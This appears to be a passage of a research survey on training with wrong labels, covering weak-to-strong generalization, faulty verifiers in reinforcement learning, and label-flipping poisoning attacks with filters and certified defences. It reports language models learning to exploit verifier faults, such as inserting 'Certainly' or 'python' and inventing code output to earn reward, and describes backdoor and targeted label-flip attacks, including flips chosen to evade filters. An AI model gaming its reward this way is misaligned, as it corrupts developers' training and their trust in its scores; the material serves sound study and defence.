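A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels may learn the task or learn to copy the weaker model's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studied this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. It measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels is closed when the strong model learns from weak labels instead. In one experiment, the image classifier AlexNet labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier using much better features reached 64.2% when trained on those labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42% of the gap.

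An appendix to the paper isolates the effect of imitation. The researchers took a language model's internal features on science questions and trained a teacher on only the first few of them. The student used all the features, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly. It was barely more accurate than the teacher. It also agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so it had learned some of the teacher's mistakes. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels that they had randomly flipped to match the teacher's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

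They then combined random errors with a teacher's own errors by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to the teacher's accuracy before the flips. The student had removed the random errors and kept the ones it could imitate.

Another test compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from a weak model, and one had random errors. The other four had errors on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions a strong model was least sure of, or the questions it most confidently got right. The results varied widely. Students learned errors on the longest questions very quickly. Students trained on the weak model's labels often improved at first and copied its mistakes later, while those trained on labels with random errors often kept improving.

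When every prompt included the weak model's answer, making imitation trivial, students recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% normally. Training with a loss that mixes the weak labels with the student's own confident predictions recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% normally.

Standard defences helped little in these experiments. Generalised cross-entropy was no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues did not tune every method fully, so better settings might change these results.

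Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when a student model can outperform the weaker teacher that labels its training data. They argue that ordinary noise models do not fit this case because a fixed teacher always gives the same input the same label, so its errors are not random. In their account, the student improves on the teacher if it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

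Suppose a rule labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It gets "an incredible waste of time" wrong. A student model trained on these labels that only counts words can copy the rule perfectly, so it learns nothing more. A student that represents meaning places this review near others that call a film a waste of time. If four of those contain "horrible", the rule labels them correctly, and a student that treats all five alike fits the labels best by predicting negative for all of them, including the one the rule got wrong.

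Lang and colleagues call this property expansion. Examples with wrong labels must have enough neighbours with correct labels, and the student must usually treat neighbours alike. Random errors easily meet the first condition, but the padded answers in the earlier example do not, because raters prefer most of them to better short answers. Most neighbours of a wrongly labelled example then have wrong labels too, and a student can copy the bias without increasing its training loss.

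## Wrong answers and faulty checkers in reinforcement learning

For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the learned preference reward with a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer earns reward. The language model writes several answers to a question, and the verifier checks each one against a reference, such as a known solution or a set of software tests. Training then makes the answers that pass more likely and the others less likely.

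The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives a passing answer a reward of 1 and a failing answer 0, and then compares the answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

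Wrong rewards can come from a wrong reference answer or from a verifier that misjudges a response. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a correct one. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors published up to September 2026 and report that rule-based verifiers mostly make false negatives, while language models used as verifiers mostly make false positives. Some language models approve a response consisting only of a colon. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based verifier had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

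### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap is 0.7, while a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. In general, the gap is

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the 0.2 that both kinds of answer receive, so the model learns which answers are better only from the gap. *J* is also the determinant of the two-class transition matrix, and it controls how noisy backward correction is.

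Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are correct, this gap is 1/0.5 = 2 with a perfect verifier and 0.7/0.497 = 1.41 with the noisy one, so the model learns about 30% more slowly with the noisy one. According to their theory, the model approaches perfect accuracy if *J* is positive, learns nothing if *J* is zero, and gets worse if *J* is negative.

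To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. The table shows the results after 1,410 training steps:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
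| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory, but the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training ended. They may never catch up if developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting version. The theory predicts that final accuracy then depends on *J*, however long training lasts.

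False positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same *J*, which may be because they left the rewards with a larger standard deviation. When one answer in eight is correct, a verifier with 70% false negatives rewards about 4% of all answers, and one with 70% false positives rewards 74%. The standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.44. Correct and wrong answers differ in average reward by 0.3 in both cases, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage more than twice as large with false negatives. False positives are not always more harmful, however. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found a best test reward of 0.886 with 50% false positives and 15% false negatives, and 0.860 with the rates swapped. It warns that swapping the rates also changes the verifier's overall accuracy unless half the answers are correct.

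The theory also explains how training can tolerate 40% random flips. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At that flip rate, *J* is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive. At 50% flips *J* is zero, and the model did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed training length, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

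### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can learn to trigger or avoid a verifier's systematic errors, but not its random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. They built different faults into the verifier and trained two models for 500 steps with each. The table shows the models' true accuracy on new sums:

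| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
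| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although with 50% false negatives OLMo ended well below its clean result. The "Certainly" fault made accuracy level off early. The models began their answers with "Certainly" and otherwise reasoned much as before. Nearly every answer soon earned a reward, so the rewards differed too little for the models to learn much from them.

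The "python" fault destroyed an ability the models already had. They learned to write Python-like code, which they could not run, and to make up its output. Answers in this style were usually wrong but always earned a reward.

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. The result depended mainly on how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" also appeared mostly in worse answers but was rarer. The model could earn rewards with correct answers instead, so it dropped the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

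The verifier's error rate at the start of training does not predict these outcomes. A verifier with the "python" fault can make few errors at first, because it errs only when a wrong answer contains that word. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so its false-negative rate was initially close to 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual.

Faults in real verifiers can be harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that pass the original ones. A small Qwen model trained for 400 steps earned 8.4 points more reward with the original tests than with the extra ones, but on new tasks it was only 0.2 points less accurate, and a loss above 0.75 points was unlikely. The share of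 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. This is probably because a wrong program that passes one task's tests rarely helps with another task, whereas the word "python" earned a reward on every task.

### Wrong reference answers

An earlier study reported that, on MATH-500, a model trained only on wrong reference answers came within five points of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined that study's dataset, which consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic check had marked as wrong. Eight of the first 20 they read were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record, and sometimes the check did not recognise a correct answer in a different format.

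They then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem and removed every supposedly wrong answer that matched one. A GPT-5 judge caught matches that the automatic comparison had missed, and a manual review of 100 examples found no mistakes by the judge. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

After training on wrong reference answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones. On problems from two mathematics competitions, it scored 10.0 points lower for AIME and 8.5 points lower for AMC. It did no better than when training rewarded it only for putting its final answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong references also lowered its scores, by an average of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

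These wrong references are easy to learn because the model already tends to give the same wrong answers. During training, its average reward was 149% higher with them than with correct references. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such references active, and calls wrong references that the model never produces inactive. When a reference is inactive, every answer to the question fails, so the model learns nothing from that question. But when Zhu and Kang used random numbers as references, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model, perhaps because lucky matches were the only source of reward.

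Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with queries in SQL, a database language. One author proposed any needed corrections for 600 of its training questions, and another checked them. They corrected 372 of the queries, or 62%. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original queries than on the corrected ones.

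Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated similar errors better. They replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, accuracy with up to 30% wrong references stayed close to accuracy with clean ones. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong, while Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong. The two studies partly measure different things, since a model can improve a lot and still end up several points below its result with clean references. Rahman and colleagues also used only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly before training, so it always had some correct answers to build on.

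### Why noise correction fails on the model's own mistakes

Noise-corrected policy gradients apply forward or backward correction to rewards. The backward version replaces each reward with

(reward − false-positive rate) / *J*

With a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, a pass counts as 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a fail as −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A correct answer then earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, as with a perfect verifier. The correction must come after GRPO has compared the answers in a group, because the comparison would cancel an earlier correction.

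Forward correction needs only the verifier's false-negative rate, which developers can estimate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, and forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real rule-based verifier, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

These corrections assume class-dependent noise, meaning that the checker's error rate depends only on whether an answer is correct or wrong. A wrong reference violates this assumption. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 but the reference says 15. The model answers eight times, giving 12 three times, 15 four times and 9 once. All three correct answers fail and four of the five wrong ones pass, so *J* is 1 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.8 for this question, compared with 1 for a question with a correct reference.

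Backward correction uses the same formula for both questions, so a pass still counts for more than a fail, and training still makes 15 more likely. Using the true average error rates does not fix this, because they cannot be used to identify which questions have a wrong reference answer. A single transition matrix failed on the mislabelled newsletters for the same reason.

Zhu and Kang tested forward correction with half of the mathematics references wrong and gave it the true noise rates. They also tested four newer variants of GRPO. None of the five methods consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct references. Models trained with forward correction on the original SQL queries scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected queries.

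### Correcting references and verifiers

Yang and colleagues had more success by changing the references during training. Their method replaces a question's reference with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and its share has been rising. With 50% active wrong references, the method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.5% to 41.9%. With 90%, the score was only 25.1%, about the same as before training.

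The small-loss rule did much worse. With 50% active wrong references, it lowered the score to 18.1%, below the untrained model's score. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all answers to a question passed or all failed, so the rule selects questions that teach the model little.

Relabelling by majority also depends on the model's most common answer being correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes training that used majority answers as the only references. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the model reinforced its own mistakes and the references became less accurate. Leaving out the wrong references kept training stable, but this requires knowing which ones are wrong.

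*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a developer can observe during RLVR is generally not enough to identify wrongly accepted answers. The paper's correction therefore uses audits, which check whether some of the answers are really correct.

Audits can also show which tests need repair. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of these rewards.

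If a trusted verifier is too expensive to use at every training step, developers can use it at some of them. Egashira and colleagues found that using it every tenth step mostly prevented the early plateaus, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. The models usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier still accepted nearly everything.

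The table compares these remedies with two others from the review by Gupta and Joshi:

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected gradients | Random errors, rejected formats, real reward models | Gains of 1 to 11 points | No consistent gain on the model's own mistakes, and no tests on learnable triggers |
| Relabelling by stable majority | Wrong references | 6 points at 50% active noise | Little help at 90% |
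| Re-checking references | Human errors in SQL queries | 6 to 12 points | Expert time |
| Repairing tests | Wrong programs that pass | More accurate rewards | Little gain in ability in short runs |
| Trusted verifier on some steps | Learnable triggers | Mostly prevents plateaus, and collapse with frequent use | The trigger remains |
| Stronger verifier | Correct answers that rules reject | Gains of about 1 to 3 points | More computing, and possible new false positives |
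| Fine-tuning a judge on known tricks | Tricks that fool language models | Prevented all eight collapses in one study | New tricks still work 9% to 31% of the time |

Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against learnable false positives during training, and each used one task or a few models. No study has shown that a single remedy works against all of random errors, wrong references and learnable triggers.

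### Gains from random rewards

One result seems to contradict the theory of *J*. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards have a *J* of zero, so the model should not have improved. Llama models gained little or got worse.

One explanation for the gains from random rewards is clipping, which limits how much a training step can change the probability of each word or word fragment. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a probability of 80% can rise by 16 percentage points, but a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. This bias towards likely words might let even random rewards strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether the bias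 provides a useful learning signal. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the bias is too small, and that some models outside the Qwen family gain from random rewards too.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. These results make memorisation a strong explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, but the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the dispute is not settled.

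The dispute matters for the other results because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results each came from a single training run. Zhu and Kang reduced the risk of memorisation by including competition problems published after their model's last update. Egashira and colleagues avoided it by generating new sums, though the faults they studied were artificial. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the tests used for software agents that work on long tasks, but no studies of how faulty tests affect the agents' training.

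## Labels changed by an attacker

In a label-flipping attack, an attacker changes some of the training labels but leaves the inputs alone. This is possible wherever labels come from outside sources, such as crowd workers, users who report spam, or another company's model.

### Aims, knowledge and budget

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% of the labels of handwritten digits lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for logistic regression and 0.6 points for a random forest.

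Some attackers try to cause particular errors without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, which makes the attack harder to notice. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, created a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify images that contain a certain pattern. They changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, and no training image contained the pattern. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

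An attacker may know only the examples they label, or may know the training method and all the model's parameters. Researchers who design defences usually assume the second case, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone finds out how it works.

An attacker's budget is the number of labels they can change. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the damage also depends on how much of the data the attacker can access. An attacker who can access half of the data and changes a tenth of those labels alters 5% of all labels, as does one who can access a tenth of the data and changes half of those labels. The first attacker often does more damage, because they have more examples to choose from.

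### Why a few chosen flips do more harm

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, 20 of which come from one shop and are easy to recognise. An attacker who changes 11 of those 20 labels to "spam", or 0.11% of all the labels, teaches the filter to block the shop, because most of the shop's emails now have the wrong label. If 11 labels were flipped at random instead, there would be about a 2% chance that any of the shop's emails was affected.

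In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues tested label flipping on 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test pictures, they could change an undefended classifier's answer by flipping at most 23 training labels, chosen separately for each picture. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that chosen flips generally lowered overall accuracy more than the same number of random flips, though their attacker could see the model and choose new flips in every round of training.

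Attackers can break the assumptions behind each family of defence. Loss correction assumes that label errors come from a fixed random process that a transition matrix can describe. In the shop example, the matrix would show almost no noise. Filters and loss-based weights assume that wrong labels have high losses, but a model can learn a cluster of matching wrong labels early in training.

Learned weights and data valuation need a trusted set that the attacker cannot change. In the earlier reweighting example, changing a single trusted label reversed the weights. Even with an unaltered trusted set, these methods miss a targeted attack if the set contains none of the kind of data targeted, such as emails from the shop or images with the backdoor pattern. Whoever computes the data values can also manipulate those values without changing any labels.

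### Tests of noise-robust training

Few studies have tested noise-robust methods against chosen flips. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *BadLabel*, tested 11 of them. They used a trained network to choose the flips, which tended to form clusters far from the boundaries between classes. The table shows the highest test accuracy that some of the methods reached during training on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels wrong:

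| Method | Symmetric noise | Instance-dependent noise | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
| T-Revision, a form of loss correction | 86.8% | 78.5% | 57.2% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| ELR | 91.3% | 82.1% | 62.6% |
| ProMix | 97.0% | 91.3% | 48.4% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 89.7% | 86.7% |

DivideMix scores 15 points higher than ordinary training under symmetric noise, but no higher when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. After five passes through the attacked data, the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones, so selecting examples by low loss favoured the wrong labels. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* points out that Co-teaching and DivideMix fail in the same settings because both need wrong labels to be harder to fit than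 correct ones. Combining them would therefore add little protection.

Robust DivideMix works well against these flips, but Zhang and colleagues designed it for them. Early in training, it perturbs the labels slightly, which raises the losses of wrong labels above those of correct ones, and then it selects examples by loss. On CIFAR-100, however, it reached 46.6% accuracy, while an older method, RoG, reached 58.6%. Few attackers could change 40% of a dataset, and smaller attacks were easier to resist. When an attacker chose which 20% of CIFAR-10 labels to flip, ProMix still reached 95.0%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary training.

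*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, a method that simulates the attack during training. FLORAL trains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose decision boundary depends on a subset of the training examples. In each round, it flips the labels of some of the most influential examples so that the model learns to depend less on any single label.

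One test of FLORAL used film reviews, with flipped labels on the 40% of training reviews that most influenced a language model. FLORAL reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the fine-tuned language model RoBERTa and 70.6% for relabelling by nearest neighbours. An ordinary SVM on features from RoBERTa reached 85.8%, so most of FLORAL's gain over RoBERTa came from using a simple classifier on fixed features.

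FLORAL helped more on a small synthetic dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, where it scored 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary SVM with no defence. A clustering filter, a reweighting method and a correction for random flips all scored between 69% and 70%, slightly worse than the ordinary SVM.

### Tests of filters

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested filters against Jha and colleagues' backdoor attack, with 1,500 changed labels in CIFAR-10. For each filter, they removed the examples it flagged, retrained the model and measured how often the attack still worked.

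Loss was a poor way to find the changed labels in an attack that relabelled dogs as cats. A loss filter would have had to discard 29,393 correctly labelled images to catch 90% of the changed labels. A nearest-neighbour check on the attacked model's own features had an AUC of 0.546, close to chance, because training had fitted the features to the changed labels. The same check had an AUC of 0.967 on DINOv2 features, which were learned without labels.

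The next table compares three filters that used DINOv2 features. Each removed the same number of images, 2,981 in the truck attack and 2,728 in the dog attack. The prototype check compares an image's features with the average features of each class and flags the image if another class fits better than its labelled one.

| Training data | Trucks with the pattern classified as deer | Dogs with the pattern classified as cats | AUC for finding changed labels, dog attack |
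|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.7% | 94.7% | – |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% | 0.959 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6% | 53.6% | 0.967 |
| Prototype check | 0.2% | 25.7% | 0.951 |
| Correct labels | 0.1% | 6.1% | – |

In the dog attack, the prototype check has the lowest AUC but gives the most protection. AUC measures the whole ranking, but a filter removes only the most suspicious few per cent of examples, and the prototype check found many more of the changed labels in that group than the other methods did.

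Dey and Islam then let the attacker choose label flips to evade a particular filter. When the attacker targeted the prototype check, it detected only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the untargeted nearest-neighbour check detected 58.5% of them. But avoiding detection also weakened the attack. After filtering, it succeeded on 14% to 24% of the images, only four or five percentage points less than without a filter. Switching to the untargeted filter brought no clear benefit.

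The study used one dataset and one type of network. DINOv2 already represents such everyday images well, but it may not do so for medical scans. Dey and Islam did not test relabelling examples, lowering their weights or using robust losses. They also did not test data valuation or weights learned from a trusted set, and neither did Zhang and colleagues or Bal and colleagues, so it is unclear how well those methods would withstand label flips chosen by an attacker.

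### Partition aggregation

A filter that stops one attack may fail against the next. Some defences instead guarantee that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by splitting the labels among many models:

1. Sort the training examples by their content, ignoring the labels, and deal them out into *k* equal parts. Changing a label then cannot move an example to another part.
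2. Train one model on the labels in each part. All the models can share features learned from the whole dataset without labels.
3. Classify a new example by a vote among the *k* models.

Each label affects only one model, so changing it can change at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds, so that a model whose labels stay the same always votes the same way.

Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that an email is legitimate. In the worst case, each changed label moves one vote from "legitimate" to "spam", which narrows the lead of 26 by two. After 12 changes the vote is 26 to 24, so the result is the same. A thirteenth change could produce a 25–25 tie, which a fixed rule decides in favour of the class that comes first in the list. The guarantee therefore covers 12 changed labels if "spam" comes first and 13 if "legitimate" does. In general, it covers

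⌊(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> − *t*)/2⌋

changed labels, where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the calculation uses the rival for which this number is smallest.

Certified accuracy at *r* flips is the share of test examples that the vote classifies correctly and is guaranteed to still classify correctly after any change to *r* labels. If the vote is right on 900 of 1,000 test images and the guarantee covers 100 flips for 600 of those, certified accuracy at 100 flips is 60%. This measure is cautious because it lets the attacker choose a different set of flips for every test image.

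The guarantee can never cover more than *k*/2 flips, so a large one needs many models. Each model then has fewer labels to learn from:

| Dataset | Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
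| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |

Going from 50 to 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by about two percentage points when there is no attack. Training the 1,000 models takes about five and a half hours on one graphics card, not counting the time to learn the shared features.

The shared features are safe only if the attacker cannot change the images. If the attacker can add or remove whole examples, each model must learn only from its own part of the training data. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack then falls to 70.2%, and certified accuracy is 50% when the attacker can add or remove only nine images.

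The guarantee also applies to backdoors, because it holds for any input, including one with the attacker's pattern. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this is true only if the pattern does not already fool a model trained on unaltered data.

### Randomised smoothing over labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues had earlier obtained guarantees by adding noise of their own. With two classes, the idea is to train many classifiers, each on a copy of the data in which every label flips with probability *q*, and take a majority vote. A few changes by an attacker make little difference among so many random ones, so they cannot overturn a large majority. If a share *p* of the classifiers agree, a simple version of the guarantee covers

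log(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) · log(*q*/(1 − *q*)))

flips, rounded down. If 99% agree, this is 19 flips at *q* = 0.4 and none at *q* = 0.1. More noise also makes a 99% majority harder to reach, so *q* involves a trade-off between the two effects. A tighter calculation covers about twice as many flips.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by using linear models fitted by least squares on fixed features, for which they can calculate a bound on *p* directly. On the dog and fish pictures, certified accuracy was 81.3% at 23 flips, where attacks on the undefended model almost always succeeded. On CIFAR-10 it was 50% at 175 flips, less than half the number of flips that Levine and Feizi later reached. The defence lowers accuracy even when there is no attack. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the smoothed classifier scored 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended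 network.

### Newer guarantees

Levine and Feizi assume that one changed label is enough to change a model's vote, which is too pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the vote. If every model in the 38 to 12 example needed ten flips to change its vote, moving 13 votes would take 130 flips, so the guarantee would rise from 12 flips to 129.

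With this calculation, fewer models can give a stronger guarantee. In one setting on CIFAR-10, the guarantee for the median correctly classified image covered 219 label flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000 models of the same type. Levine and Feizi had reported a higher figure, 392, with a different type of model, so the main advance is needing far fewer models.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all the data. They regularise it so strongly that its prediction becomes a weighted vote of the training labels, in which examples more similar to the test input count for more. This lets them calculate exactly how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change the prediction. Some CIFAR-10 test images kept their guarantee up to about 1,000 flips, whereas Levine and Feizi could certify none beyond 500. But the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide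 networks. For real networks it is an approximation that improves with width.

These numbers are still small compared with the number of labels changed in known attacks. Jha and colleagues changed 1,000 labels in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam changed 1,500, so the guarantees would not have covered most images in either case.

### Correct labels are not part of the guarantee

All these guarantees limit how much a given number of label changes can affect a prediction. They do not show that the labels were right before the attack. In the newsletter example, annotators mark 80% of legitimate newsletters as spam. If the data is split among 50 models, each probably learns to block newsletters, and the vote may well be 50 to 0. The prediction is then guaranteed to survive at least 24 label flips, the maximum for 50 models when the runner-up wins ties, even though it is wrong.

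Certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, can be used to detect the problem only if the test labels are correct. The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the number of labels the attacker changed, which cannot be determined from the data. A company might estimate this limit from access records, for example by counting the labels that any one annotator could have altered.
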